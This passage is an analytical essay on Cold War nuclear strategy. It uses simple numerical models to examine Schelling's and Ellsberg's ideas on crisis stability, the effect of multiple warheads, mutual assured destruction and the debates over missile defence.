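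Schelling's model produced a spiral of mutual fear when he added a warning system that makes mistakes. If its operators act on weaker signals, they will catch more real attacks but also mistake more harmless objects, such as seagulls, for bombers. A frightened government will accept weaker signals, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy then has more to fear and accepts weaker signals too.

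Whether this gets out of control depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point whenever the other's rises by one point. A scare that adds one point on one side adds half a point on the other, which adds a quarter of a point back on the first, and so on. The first side's total increase levels off at about 1.33 points. If each side instead reacts to a one-point rise with 1.2 points of its own, each increase is larger than the last. Schelling's condition for the fears to settle down is that the product of the two rates of reaction is less than one.

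### A simplified model of the decision to strike

The model in this subsection is simpler than Schelling's. It follows one that Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, presented in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

Suppose that a government loses nothing if there is peace, *a* if it strikes first, and *b* if it waits and the enemy strikes. Both *a* and *b* are very large, but *b* is larger, because striking first destroys some of the enemy's weapons. Let *q* be the government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike. The expected loss from waiting is *q* times *b*, so striking first looks better once *q* is greater than *a*/*b*. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk".

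| Situation | Cost of striking first (*a*) | Cost of being struck (*b*) | Threshold (*a*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy's forces are vulnerable | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Enemy's forces can survive | 95 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Vulnerable forces, both costs halved | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |

If the enemy's forces are vulnerable, a government that sees a 60 percent chance of attack has reason to strike first. If those forces can survive and retaliate, striking first is almost as bad as being attacked first, so the government would have to be nearly certain that an attack is coming before it had reason to strike. This is why Schelling wanted both sides to have missile submarines.

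Halving both costs does not change the threshold, so smaller bombs might make the war half as bad without making anyone less tempted to start it. The advantage of going first depends on the gap between *a* and *b*, and a measure that reduces the damage can widen that gap. For example, a missile defence that works best against a weakened retaliation would reduce *a* more than *b*.

Ellsberg used his model to restate Wohlstetter's objection to the exposed American missiles in Europe, which were better at making a first strike than at surviving one. If they raised the Soviet *a* from 60 to 62 but *b* from 100 to 130, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.60 to about 0.48. Soviet leaders would also see that the United States now had more to gain from attacking, so they might raise their estimate of *q*. The missiles could therefore weaken deterrence even though they added to the weapons aimed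 at Moscow.

Assuming that peace brings no losses can make the threshold look too high. Jervis objects that the usual account of crisis stability compares striking first with striking second and leaves out what a government expects from continued peace. Ellsberg had allowed for this, and mentioned lost allies and uprisings at home as things that could make peace look worse. If a government expects a loss of *c* from peace, the threshold becomes (*a* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*). With *a* at 60 and *b* at 100, an expected loss of 40 lowers the threshold to 0.33. With *a* at 95, the same loss still leaves it at about 0.92. Survivable forces therefore restrain even a government in a bad position, but they cannot restrain one that thinks peace would be worse than the war it could start.

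Nobody can measure these losses, and leaders in a crisis may not calculate at all. Ellsberg described his framework as "a machine for asking useful questions", and it works best for comparing one weapon or deployment with another.

### Why the number of warheads on a missile matters

Schelling used arithmetic to argue that a high limit on missiles could be safer than a low one. He supposed that a country needed 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. A cheat would therefore have to hide more missiles under a higher limit. Schelling admitted that this missile duel was too specialised to be a strong argument for an arms race.

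He assumed one warhead per missile. Engineers later developed the MIRV, which puts several warheads on one missile and can send each to a different target, and this greatly changes the arithmetic of a first strike.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one country fires all its missiles, one at each enemy silo, it will destroy about 800. That leaves the victim with about 200 missiles and the attacker with none.

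If every missile now carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire just 200 missiles and send two warheads to each of the 1,000 silos. The chance that a silo survives both is 0.2 times 0.2, or 0.04, so the victim has about 40 missiles left. The attacker still has 800.

| Missiles per side | Warheads per missile | Total warheads per side | Missiles the attacker fires | Victim's missiles left | Attacker's missiles left |
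|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 800 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 80 |

The last row shows what would happen if the two countries agreed to scrap nine-tenths of their missiles but kept ten warheads on each one left. The attacker would still end up with twenty times as many missiles as its victim, which would have only four. Before the attack, each side would have as many warheads as in the first row, where attacking made no sense. Striking first gives an advantage here because a missile with ten warheads can destroy several silos, and ten warheads in one silo make a single, very valuable target. A treaty that spread the same warheads over more missiles would do more for stability than one that cut the total but left many warheads on each missile.

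The example leaves out submarines and bombers, and it assumes that the victim waits for the warheads to land. A government that expected to lose 960 of its 1,000 missiles might plan to fire them on the first warning, which would bring back the problems of false alarms. But the 40 surviving missiles in the second row carry 400 warheads, enough to devastate any country's cities.

How much the attacker has gained therefore depends on what its leaders think nuclear weapons are for. Jervis argued that if both sides believe an all-out war would devastate them, neither has much incentive to strike first. Leaders are tempted to when they care about having more warheads left than the enemy. He thought this temptation would probably be too weak to matter in calm times but could be dangerous in a crisis. Surviving missiles are not much use if nobody can order their crews to fire, and Jervis considered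 command posts and communications a more serious weakness than multiple warheads, since governments can make them less vulnerable but never entirely safe.

### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and strategic stability

The first-strike model and the missile exchange both concern crisis stability, which means that neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither side's weapons programme gives the other a strong reason to build more. Two countries can have one kind of stability without the other.

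Schelling illustrates arms races with two countries that each feel safe as long as the other has less than twice as many missiles. They could stop building at 1,000 and 1,500 missiles as easily as at 100 and 150, because only the ratio matters. If each instead insisted on having one and a half times as many as the other, no pair of numbers would satisfy both, and they would never stop building, however much they knew about each other.

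In 1960 the Americans lacked information more than the Soviets did, and Schelling suggested that Soviet leaders might prefer them to know the truth. If the United States overestimated Soviet forces and began a crash programme in response, keeping up would cost the Soviet Union money and might make war more likely. But Soviet leaders would need to offer convincing evidence without showing American planners where to aim. This would be difficult with mobile missiles, because constant movement makes them hard to count as well as hard to target.

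The term "strategic stability" covers both conditions, and writers disagree about what else it includes. Schelling recalled in 2013 that "we all knew what was meant by stability". But James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist quoted by Gavin, found that people had been calling for new definitions almost since the term appeared, and that its supporters had never agreed on one.

The confusion goes back to the beginning. Gavin reports Wilson's finding that Jerome Wiesner took the idea from engineering and cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, while Schelling took it from economics. In his later essay, Wilson traces Schelling's version to the models of national income he had built as a young follower of John Maynard Keynes. Economists in that tradition called an equilibrium stable if the economy returned to it after a disturbance, as a rounded dish comes to rest after being nudged.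 A pencil balanced on its end is also in equilibrium, but a slight touch knocks it over. Schelling's condition for two frightened governments to settle down has the same mathematical form as the one he had used for income and spending.

In 1961 Schelling defined the stability of mutual deterrence by how well it could withstand accidents, alarms, political events and new technology. Wohlstetter and others used "stability" more narrowly, to describe forces that could survive an attack. Wilson argues that they attached the word to policies they already favoured, and that Schelling knew little about what a secure force required when he wrote the 1958 paper. This is a fair account of the word's origins, but Ellsberg's threshold shows how survivable forces contribute to stability, whatever people's motives for adopting the term.

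The political theorist S. M. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, argues instead that Schelling treated the nuclear standoff as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If that were always true, stability would be impossible. In Schelling's chapter, however, the surprise-attack game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma only when the probability of an irrational attack is too high. Amadae's reading fits better with his discussion of warning systems, where he did find a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each government makes its own system more sensitive and both end up in greater danger.

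### The stability-instability paradox

If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in the mid-1960s, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox. Schelling and Halperin had already conceded in 1961, in a passage Jervis quotes, that agreements which made a local war less likely to become a total war might make local wars more likely. They thought this could be a reasonable tradeoff.

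This stability seriously weakened America's protection of its allies. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe against Soviet armies that many people thought could overrun it, and the promise depended on the threat of nuclear war. That threat became less believable as both superpowers became safer from a first strike. Critics such as the strategist Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not accept so much crisis stability.

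Jervis replies that this would follow only if governments could keep small wars from becoming large ones. They cannot be sure of doing so, because a conflict may escape their control. Schelling called a threat based on this danger "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can take a limited step that might lead to all-out war, which is more credible than threatening to start one deliberately because it is less obviously suicidal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer ordered an American U-2 shot down against Moscow's wishes, and the incident helped convince Kennedy that the crisis could not continue.

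Jervis's answer makes stability partly self-defeating. If governments are cautious because they fear losing control, an arrangement that removed this fear would make them less cautious. He expected leaders to take bolder risks if they believed crises were safe. He also noted in 1991 that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a major crisis. That counts against the simplest version of the paradox, although wars continued in other parts of the world.

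In *On Escalation and Deterrence*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool (1961) thought Schelling's colleagues were worrying about the wrong kind of war. He judged a deliberate nuclear strike unlikely over the following ten years, even with the vulnerable weapons of the time, and thought escalation from a limited war was by far the most important danger. His rule was that a war tends to grow until the losing side would be worse off by taking one more step. In Korea, for example, the United States did not bomb airfields in Manchuria, which Pool thought was because the bombing might have won the war and the Soviet Union would have answered with something worse.

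Pool agreed that countries should avoid weapons that were useful only for a first strike. He added that they needed conventional forces strong enough to keep them from losing a small war and then wanting to escalate it. Secure missiles cannot prevent such a loss, and the first-strike model does not cover this risk because it starts with a government already considering whether to launch.

### Do weapons cause wars?

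In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling wrote that the likelihood of war depended heavily on the military technology of the time, and that the United States and the Soviet Union were "trapped by our military technology". If he was wrong, making weapons safer might do little to prevent war.

Gavin thinks he was wrong, and that he and his colleagues misread history. Strategists often cited the outbreak of the First World War. In their version, every army's plans depended on mobilising quickly, so one country's precautions forced the next to act, and Europe stumbled into a war that hardly anyone wanted. Gavin reports that most historians now see the war as the result of deliberate political choices that mobilisation timetables did not dictate. He quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who argues that strategists should have asked what political leaders could have done differently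 in July 1914 and in the years before.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, which was the standard example of a surprise attack, the American and Japanese governments both understood that war was very likely. By December 1941 the United States had demanded that Japan abandon its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its conquests in China and South-East Asia. The war itself was therefore not unexpected, though the choice of target surprised American commanders, who had thought the Philippines more likely. Gavin makes a similar point about arms races. Britain and France had the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century and never came close to fighting each other.

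Jervis, who is far more sympathetic to arms control, concedes much of this. He found it hard to name a single war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it started. In his view, political conflicts cause most wars, and the early arms controllers took the political background for granted when they should have examined it. Their focus on immediate attack also led them to neglect the danger that a government would start a war because it was slowly losing ground.

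The rarity of accidental wars before 1945 is weaker evidence about accidental nuclear wars than it seems, for reasons that come largely from Jervis too. Schelling and his colleagues never claimed that weapons could cause a war between countries that had no quarrel, and American officials did not fear British bombers. In the same essay Schelling wrote that technology had "exacerbated" tendencies toward war that lay in the political conflict. The governments of 1914 and 1941 could also hope to gain something by fighting. When a war would ruin both sides, Jervis finds it hard to see how one could begin unless someone believed that it was coming anyway and that striking first was better.

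The Berlin crisis of 1961 offers some evidence that the temptation to strike first was real. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and senior White House officials briefly considered a limited nuclear first strike on Soviet military targets in case the crisis turned violent. The dispute was entirely political, but nobody would have studied such a strike if Soviet forces had been sure to survive it.

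In the first-strike model, political conflict is the main influence on *q*, each government's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked, while weapons determine the threshold that *q* has to reach. The historians have shown that Schelling and his colleagues paid too little attention to *q*. The easing of tension over Berlin supports them. Gavin attributes it to political bargains in 1963, when the United States agreed to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on the city. The United States still had a very large nuclear advantage at the time, so the bargains did not depend on a stable balance.

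### Schelling's Berlin memo

West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside East Germany, and Western troops could not have held it against a determined attack. Khrushchev had been threatening its status since late 1958. In July 1961 Kennedy had to consider what he would do if Soviet-bloc forces destroyed an American division on the road to the city.

Schelling sent Kennedy a paper, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", dated 5 July. Kennedy took it to his family's house at Hyannis Port later that month, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that it had made a "deep impression". By Gavin's account, Schelling did not think Soviet leaders would believe an early American threat to start an all-out war over Berlin. He also saw little purpose in using nuclear weapons to win the local battle, which would either pause or escalate into general war. If the United States used such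 weapons at all, it should use them to make Soviet leaders feel that the danger was rising and that they should settle, with the destruction of the target incidental to that message. As Gavin reads the paper, this meant being ready to carry out a demonstration strike on Soviet territory.

This is the threat that leaves something to chance, applied with nuclear explosions, and it is hard to reconcile with the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Stability measures are supposed to reassure the enemy that no attack is coming, whereas a demonstration strike is supposed to make the enemy less sure. Suppose the Soviet threshold is 0.6. An American explosion that raises Soviet leaders' estimate of *q* from 0.1 to 0.4 might frighten them into a concession, but one that raises it to 0.7 gives them a reason to launch everything they have. Kennedy could not have known in advance which effect an explosion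 would have.

Looking back in 1983, Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official in the Kennedy administration, put the objection more plainly and called the whole thing "a mug's game". If the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, and the United States would then use twelve. Sooner or later someone would decide that a full first strike offered the real advantage.

Gavin regards the two sides of Schelling's work as close to contradictory, and Trachtenberg found the same tension in most of the leading strategists of the period. Gavin thinks the tension arose because the United States wanted its nuclear weapons to protect distant allies and keep them from building their own bombs, as well as to keep itself safe. It could not easily protect or restrain its allies if it simply accepted that the two superpowers were equally vulnerable.

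Wilson offers a way to reconcile the two ideas by suggesting that Schelling thought of a risky threat as a shock to a stable system, like the shocks in his economic models. A government can risk disturbing a system that will settle again. If both sides have survivable forces and a threshold near 0.95, a risky threat may put pressure on the enemy without provoking an attack.

That may explain how Schelling could hold both views, but it does not make the memo good advice for 1961. He was proposing to disturb the nuclear balance before either government had made it stable. The Soviet Union still had only a few long-range missiles, and Kennedy's officials were looking at ways to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike, so Soviet leaders had good reason to fear for their weapons.

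## Populations as hostages and the case against defending them

The kind of stable balance Schelling wanted protects missiles and leaves people exposed. He acknowledged this in 1960, when he wrote that a standoff between two retaliatory forces was in some ways equivalent to "an exchange of hostages".

He suggested that ancient despots may have understood better than modern governments how to keep the peace with someone they hated. They exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass, met in public so that neither could massacre the other, and even exchanged spies so that each would get reliable information. When two kings each sent a son to live at the other's court, each could punish the other for breaking his word, so neither had to trust the other.

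This works only if the king cares about his son, the rival can harm the boy if the king attacks, and the rival has nothing to gain from harming him while the peace lasts. A prince who commanded an army would make a poor hostage, because his captor might kill him to weaken the enemy.

In the nuclear version, the hostages are civilians who stay at home, within reach of the other side's missiles. Killing the people of Minsk would not have protected American bombers, so Schelling saw some virtue in "inhumane" weapons that could destroy cities but not missiles. He admitted that the idea "rather shakes the disarmament tradition", since campaigners had spent decades trying to keep civilians out of war.

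The same reasoning makes defending cities suspicious. A king who quietly brings his hostage son home may be planning to attack. Similarly, a country that protects its people reduces the penalty for its own aggression, whereas protecting its missiles preserves its ability to retaliate. Its rival has to worry about efforts to protect the population even if the country's motives are innocent.

A king gave up one or two relatives as hostages, whereas two governments put whole populations at risk without asking them. Schelling thought that exchanging a son for a daughter might let a little affection grow in later generations, but it is hard to see how missiles could do that. The analogy helps explain why mutual exposure might restrain governments, but it does not show that they are entitled to arrange it.

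People who argue about mutual vulnerability use the term in three ways. It can mean the fact that each side could destroy the other's society even after being attacked. It can mean a planning standard for how much retaliatory force a government should buy. Or it can mean a goal, where a government deliberately leaves its own people exposed because it thinks this makes war less likely. Someone can accept the fact and reject the goal, and much of the dispute over missile defence was about whether accepting the fact led to accepting the goal.

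### The assured destruction standard

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, initially proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at Soviet forces and hold back from attacking cities, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones. He made the proposal in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) explains why McNamara gave up the policy of targeting Soviet missiles. Talk of fighting a nuclear war like a conventional one frightened the public, and the policy had no obvious upper limit because every new Soviet missile was another target. The Strategic Air Command asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. William Kaufmann, an adviser to McNamara, remembered him repeatedly asking where the ceiling was.

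McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech of September 1967 defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. In January 1968 he told Congress that being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population would be an effective deterrent. The standard also required the ability to destroy half of Soviet industry. Three years earlier he had given higher figures of a quarter to a third of the population and two-thirds of industry.

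The numbers owed a good deal to diminishing returns. McNamara's 1968 statement to Congress included these estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

The first warheads would hit the biggest cities, leaving less for later ones to destroy. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads would destroy one more percentage point of industry. McNamara's staff therefore decided that bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles should each be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons, so that any one of them could meet the standard if the other two failed.

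None of this measured what Soviet leaders feared. The table shows the point beyond which extra warheads add little damage, which is a reason to stop buying them. But far less damage might deter a government, or, in a desperate crisis, no amount might be enough. Kaufmann later called assured destruction a "white lie" and said that its main purpose was to fend off the Air Force.

It was not a war plan either. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told the magazine, "We never targeted cities." That is hard to reconcile with the command's 1956 list, which named population as a target. In later decades, however, American planners did aim mostly at military forces and the industries that supported them. Many of these targets were in or near cities, and the attacks would still have killed tens of millions of people.

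The standard was also one-sided, because it required the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet Union but did not require the reverse. Mutual vulnerability became a goal only when officials and their advisers argued that the United States should avoid threatening the Soviet ability to retaliate.

Carl Kaysen, who had been deputy national security adviser under Kennedy, argued in 1968 that a country with a secure retaliatory force could wait to see what its enemy deployed instead of responding to every forecast. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes him at length. Kaysen feared that multiple-warhead missiles, combined with wider missile defences, would destroy both sides' confidence in their retaliatory forces, because neither could be sure how many of its weapons would survive an attack and get through.

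### What 200 interceptors would do

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) intercepts incoming missiles or their warheads. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and a first strike by either would destroy 800 of the other's. One now builds 200 interceptors to protect its cities. Each interceptor can engage one warhead and has a 0.7 chance of stopping it, so together they stop about 140.

| Attack on the defended country | Warheads launched | Warheads stopped | Warheads that land |
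|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy strikes first | 1,000 | 140 | 860 |
| Enemy retaliates after losing 800 warheads | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Enemy retaliates after adding 140 warheads that survive | 340 | 140 | 200 |

A modest defence is most useful to the side that starts the war. The interceptors stop 70 percent of the retaliation if the defended country strikes first, but only 14 percent of the attack if the enemy does, which still leaves the defended country in ruins.

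Interceptors lower the threshold in Ellsberg's model, which is the chance of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting. McNamara's estimates are a rough guide to the losses in any large industrial country. Without interceptors, a government that strikes first loses about 21 percent of its people to the 200 warheads fired in retaliation, and one that waits and is attacked loses about 42 percent, so the threshold is 0.5. With interceptors, the losses are perhaps 10 percent and 40 percent, and the threshold falls to about 0.25.

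The enemy can anticipate this. To still land 200 warheads in retaliation, it needs another 140 that will survive a first strike. Once it has them, both countries have spent money and the defended country is no safer. It may be in more danger, because a cautious enemy will not count on the interceptors failing 30 percent of the time. If the enemy assumes they work perfectly, it will add 200 survivable warheads. A full attack would then land 1,060, more than if nobody had built interceptors.

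Whether the enemy will keep up depends largely on relative cost. Each interceptor cancels 0.7 of a warhead, so the defender spends less than the attacker only if an interceptor costs less than 70 percent as much as an extra surviving warhead. In the late 1960s critics of missile defence had good reason to think that an interceptor would cost more than that. A missile can carry several warheads, adding one is fairly cheap, and light decoys are cheaper still. The defender also has to pay for radars, which the attacker can try to destroy first.

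The comparison changes if the new warheads are vulnerable. If only a fifth would survive a first strike, the enemy needs 700 to have 140 left, and an interceptor could then cost as much as three and a half warheads and still be worth buying. Submarines weaken this case for defense, since most of the warheads at sea would survive.

### Brennan turns against mutual vulnerability

Brennan, who had edited the 1960 *Daedalus* issue, became the best-known opponent of this reasoning. He had moved to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation that Herman Kahn helped found in 1961. He still wanted the United States to be able to retaliate, but he also wanted it to defend its people.

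President Richard Nixon proposed a missile defence called Safeguard in 1969, mainly to protect American missile silos, which the hostage reasoning considered acceptable. Brennan (1969), in *For the ABM*, supported Safeguard but thought it was far too small and protected the wrong thing. He wanted both superpowers to build much larger defences to save lives, instead of more offensive missiles. He warned that war could happen and that the world had so far been lucky.

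In "The Case for Missile Defense", published in *Foreign Affairs* the same year, Brennan used McNamara's own figures. McNamara had estimated that certain possible wars in the mid-1970s would kill 120 million Americans if the country had no significant missile defence. With defences costing $10 billion to $20 billion, the estimate fell to between 10 million and 40 million. Brennan thought the country might recover economically from the smaller loss within five to ten years, but might never recover from the larger one.

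These estimates assumed that the Soviet Union would not enlarge its forces in response, but McNamara expected that it would. By these estimates, defences that cut American deaths in a war from 120 million to 40 million would raise the expected number of deaths only if they made war more than three times as likely. If they cut deaths to 10 million, war would have to become more than twelve times as likely.

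Brennan also proposed a different test of deterrence, which was that the United States should be able to do at least as much harm to the Soviet Union as the Soviet Union had done, or could still do, to the United States. Two well-defended countries that could kill relatively few of each other's people could both meet this test, but they could not both meet McNamara's standard.

Defences might even make disarmament easier. If each country could stop most of a small attack, the fifty hidden bombs that worried Frye would matter less, and both sides could make deep cuts in their arsenals without the inspections that the Soviet Union refused. Brennan imagined defences as an umbrella under which people could feel reasonably safe while their governments negotiated.

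Brennan stated his moral and political objections most clearly in a 1971 article in the journal *Orbis*. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) quotes the main passages. Brennan asked readers to imagine a "mined-city system", in which each superpower let the other plant nuclear mines under its major cities. He was sure most Americans would revolt at the idea that this was a sensible way to provide for the common defence, and he thought mutual assured destruction was much the same.

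By Schelling's criterion, the mines would be nearly ideal. They could not destroy a missile silo, so they would give nobody a reason to strike first, and no defence could intercept them. A defender of mutual vulnerability could object that mines are easier to sabotage or set off by mistake, and that foreign agents would need permanent access to the cities. These differences are real, but they are not why most people find the idea appalling. Brennan's example shows that people may tolerate an arrangement because it came about through a series of separate weapons programmes, even though they would never have agreed to it.

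The moral objection was that American retaliation would mostly kill people who had no part in their leaders' decision to attack. Brennan wrote that governments should not deliberately create a permanent system in which millions of innocent people would "by intention, be exterminated" if the system failed. He did not claim that the United States could escape mutual vulnerability at once, but he thought it should be looking for a way out, "not ways to enshrine it".

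Brennan added the word "mutual" to "assured destruction" to get the acronym MAD. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates this to 1969, while some reference works give 1962. Scholars usually cite his "Strategic Alternatives", published in the *New York Times* in two parts on 24 and 25 May 1971, which called mutual assured destruction almost literally mad as a goal. He was attacking the decision to preserve the condition and did not deny that it existed. The name caught on, and by the mid-1970s Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* was using it as the ordinary term for the doctrine.

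### The Hudson Institute reports

In March 1972, two months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, Brennan, Kahn and their colleague Edward Boylan completed two reports for the Pentagon. They set out the arguments for and against assured destruction, though their own sympathies are fairly obvious.

They found that its critics fell into two groups. Some wanted offensive forces that could win a nuclear war, or at least leave the Soviet Union worse off. General Thomas Power, who had run the Strategic Air Command, believed that Soviet leaders would attack only if they expected to win, so the United States had to convince them that they would lose. Others, including Brennan, wanted to put defences first. Both groups thought that the prospect of ending a war worse off than its opponent would deter an enemy more than the total number of deaths would.

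Boylan and colleagues conceded that forces built to win a war would put the other side under some pressure to strike first. They thought defences would reduce that pressure if both sides had enough of them, because interceptors would protect missiles as well as cities.

To test this, suppose each country in the interceptor example keeps 1,000 warheads on single-warhead missiles but now has 3,000 interceptors, enough for three shots at every incoming warhead. The chance that a warhead gets past all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, so an attack by 1,000 warheads on cities would land about 27. If the attacker aimed at silos instead, the 27 that got through would destroy about 22 missiles. The victim would fire back the other 978, and about 26 warheads would land on the attacker, so striking first would be hardly better than waiting.

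Brennan's critics were right about a small defence of cities, but a very large defence of everything could be stable, as he argued. It would need a firm limit on offensive weapons, and its interceptors must not all fail for the same reason. If decoys reduced each interceptor's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.3, about 343 of the 1,000 warheads would land.

Jerome Wiesner, who strongly opposed missile defence, accepted part of this. He said in 1969 that if both sides could freeze their offensive forces and build only defences, anti-ballistic missiles might be a good buy. But he did not believe this would happen, because as the defences grew, people would argue that the offensive forces could no longer guarantee deterrence and had to grow too. Boylan and colleagues answered that nobody had tried, and that Wiesner's belief might be self-fulfilling.

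Boylan and colleagues also doubted that the Soviet Union would automatically respond to American defences with more missiles. They pointed out that when the United States greatly improved its air defences in the 1950s, the Soviet Union did not build a much better bomber force. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Soviet Union was putting its effort into missiles, which air defences could not stop. The United States itself developed multiple warheads partly to get past Soviet missile defences.

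Their point about civil defence is stronger. Soviet manuals claimed that evacuating cities before an attack could limit deaths to 5 to 8 percent of the population. The physicist Eugene Wigner estimated that the United States really held no more than five million Russians hostage. When the columnist Joseph Alsop put this to McNamara, he replied, "If true, it's not enough." On that view, assured destruction would require the United States to build more weapons because Soviet citizens had become safer. Wigner's estimate depended on an evacuation that American intelligence would probably notice, and the evacuees would have had no cities or factories to go back to. Even so, a standard that people had defended as a way to end the arms race could also prolong it.

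The deepest disagreement was over how leaders think about losses. McGeorge Bundy, who had left the White House, argued in 1969 that any real political leader would see one hydrogen bomb on one city as a catastrophic blunder. Ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history". If he was right, a country with a few dozen secure missiles could deter anyone, and the 27 warheads that got through Brennan's imagined defence would deter as well as 1,000.

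Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force, was less sure. He thought Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if they expected the United States to cease to exist while their own country recovered and dominated Europe. Calculation cannot settle this. But Bundy's claim, if true, is also a reason to tolerate defences, since even very good ones would leave enough danger to frighten any government. His claim does not show how a government could limit the damage if someone is not frightened, or if a war starts by mistake.

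### Iklé's critique and Reagan's speech

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences so tightly that it ruled out Brennan's alternative for the time being. Fred Iklé, a strategist who had worked at RAND, continued the attack in "Can Nuclear Deterrence Last Out the Century?", which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1973. He became director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later that year.

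Iklé objected to three beliefs that he thought had become dogma among strategists: that nuclear forces existed almost entirely to retaliate against a surprise attack, that retaliation had to be swift and massive, and that it had to kill a large part of the enemy's population. He compared killing the population to the mass killing of hostages, which people had condemned since the Dark Ages. He also thought that strategists had worked so hard on deterring a calculated attack that they had neglected accidents, unauthorised launches and leaders who did not calculate.

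Part of Iklé's remedy was to give up rapid retaliation, which survivable forces made unnecessary, so that an accident would be less likely to turn into a war. He also wanted the United States to threaten military and industrial targets in ways that would kill fewer people.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who directed the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, replied in the same journal. According to a 1974 summary in the Congressional Record, he thought Iklé had greatly exaggerated how rigid American doctrine and weapons were, since an instant, all-out attack was far from the only option. More fundamentally, he argued that neither technology nor strategy could change the mutual hostage relationship, so calling for an alternative to deterrence was futile.

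Panofsky's answer addresses Iklé's hope of escaping mutual vulnerability, but not his proposal to slow retaliation. Two countries can be hostages to each other and still take an hour, or a day, to decide whether an attack has really happened. Slower retaliation fits well with Schelling's idea of stability, because both depend on forces that can survive an attack.

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan argued for defending people. "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?" he asked. He called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The following year the government set up the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to study interceptors on the ground and in space.

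Reagan's reasoning was close to Brennan's, but Reagan hoped that future technology could make ballistic missiles useless. Brennan had wanted to deploy the interceptors of his day and accept that some warheads would get through. Reagan's goal appealed more to the public but was much easier for physicists to attack, because a defence can save many lives and still fall far short of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

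Reagan admitted in the speech that defences combined with offensive weapons could look like a sign of aggressive policy. Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. Andropov had obvious reasons to say so, but the interceptor example shows he also had a real argument.

### "MAD versus NUTS"

"MAD versus NUTS", published in *Foreign Affairs* at the end of 1981, before Reagan's speech, is the best-known defence of the view that mutual vulnerability is inescapable. Panofsky wrote it with Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They used "NUTS", short for "nuclear utilization target selection", to mean the belief that careful targeting and good defences could make nuclear weapons usable in a war.

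Keeny and Panofsky argued that MAD was a physical consequence of the power and number of nuclear weapons, and that no doctrine could abolish it. They compared air defence in the Second World War with defence against nuclear weapons. If a country shot down only 10 percent of the bombers in each conventional raid, the attacker would have about a third of its force left after ten raids, and few air forces could sustain such losses. But if a country shot down 90 percent of a force carrying nuclear bombs, the other 10 percent could destroy its cities in a single raid, before it had time to wear the attacker down.

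They also doubted that governments could fight a limited nuclear war by aiming only at weapons. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had estimated in 1979 that an attack on American missile silos could kill as many as 20 million people, largely through fallout. A president facing losses on that scale might not recognise the attack as limited.

This argument was very strong for the large arsenals of 1981. It assumes that a small fraction of the attacking force is enough to destroy a society, which would be less certain with smaller arsenals, and that the attacker can always afford to send more, which would be less certain if interceptors were cheap. Keeny and Panofsky therefore gave good reasons to think that the mutual hostage condition would last, but physics did not fix it as it fixes the explosive power of a bomb.

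If nobody can defend cities, it is not obvious why governments should need a treaty to stop them from trying. The usual answer is that a defence which is hopeless against a full attack may still be useful against a weakened retaliation, or may look useful enough to make the other side build more missiles. The case for mutual vulnerability as a goal therefore depends on how governments react to defences rather than on the physical impossibility of defending cities.

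### Getting from vulnerability to defence

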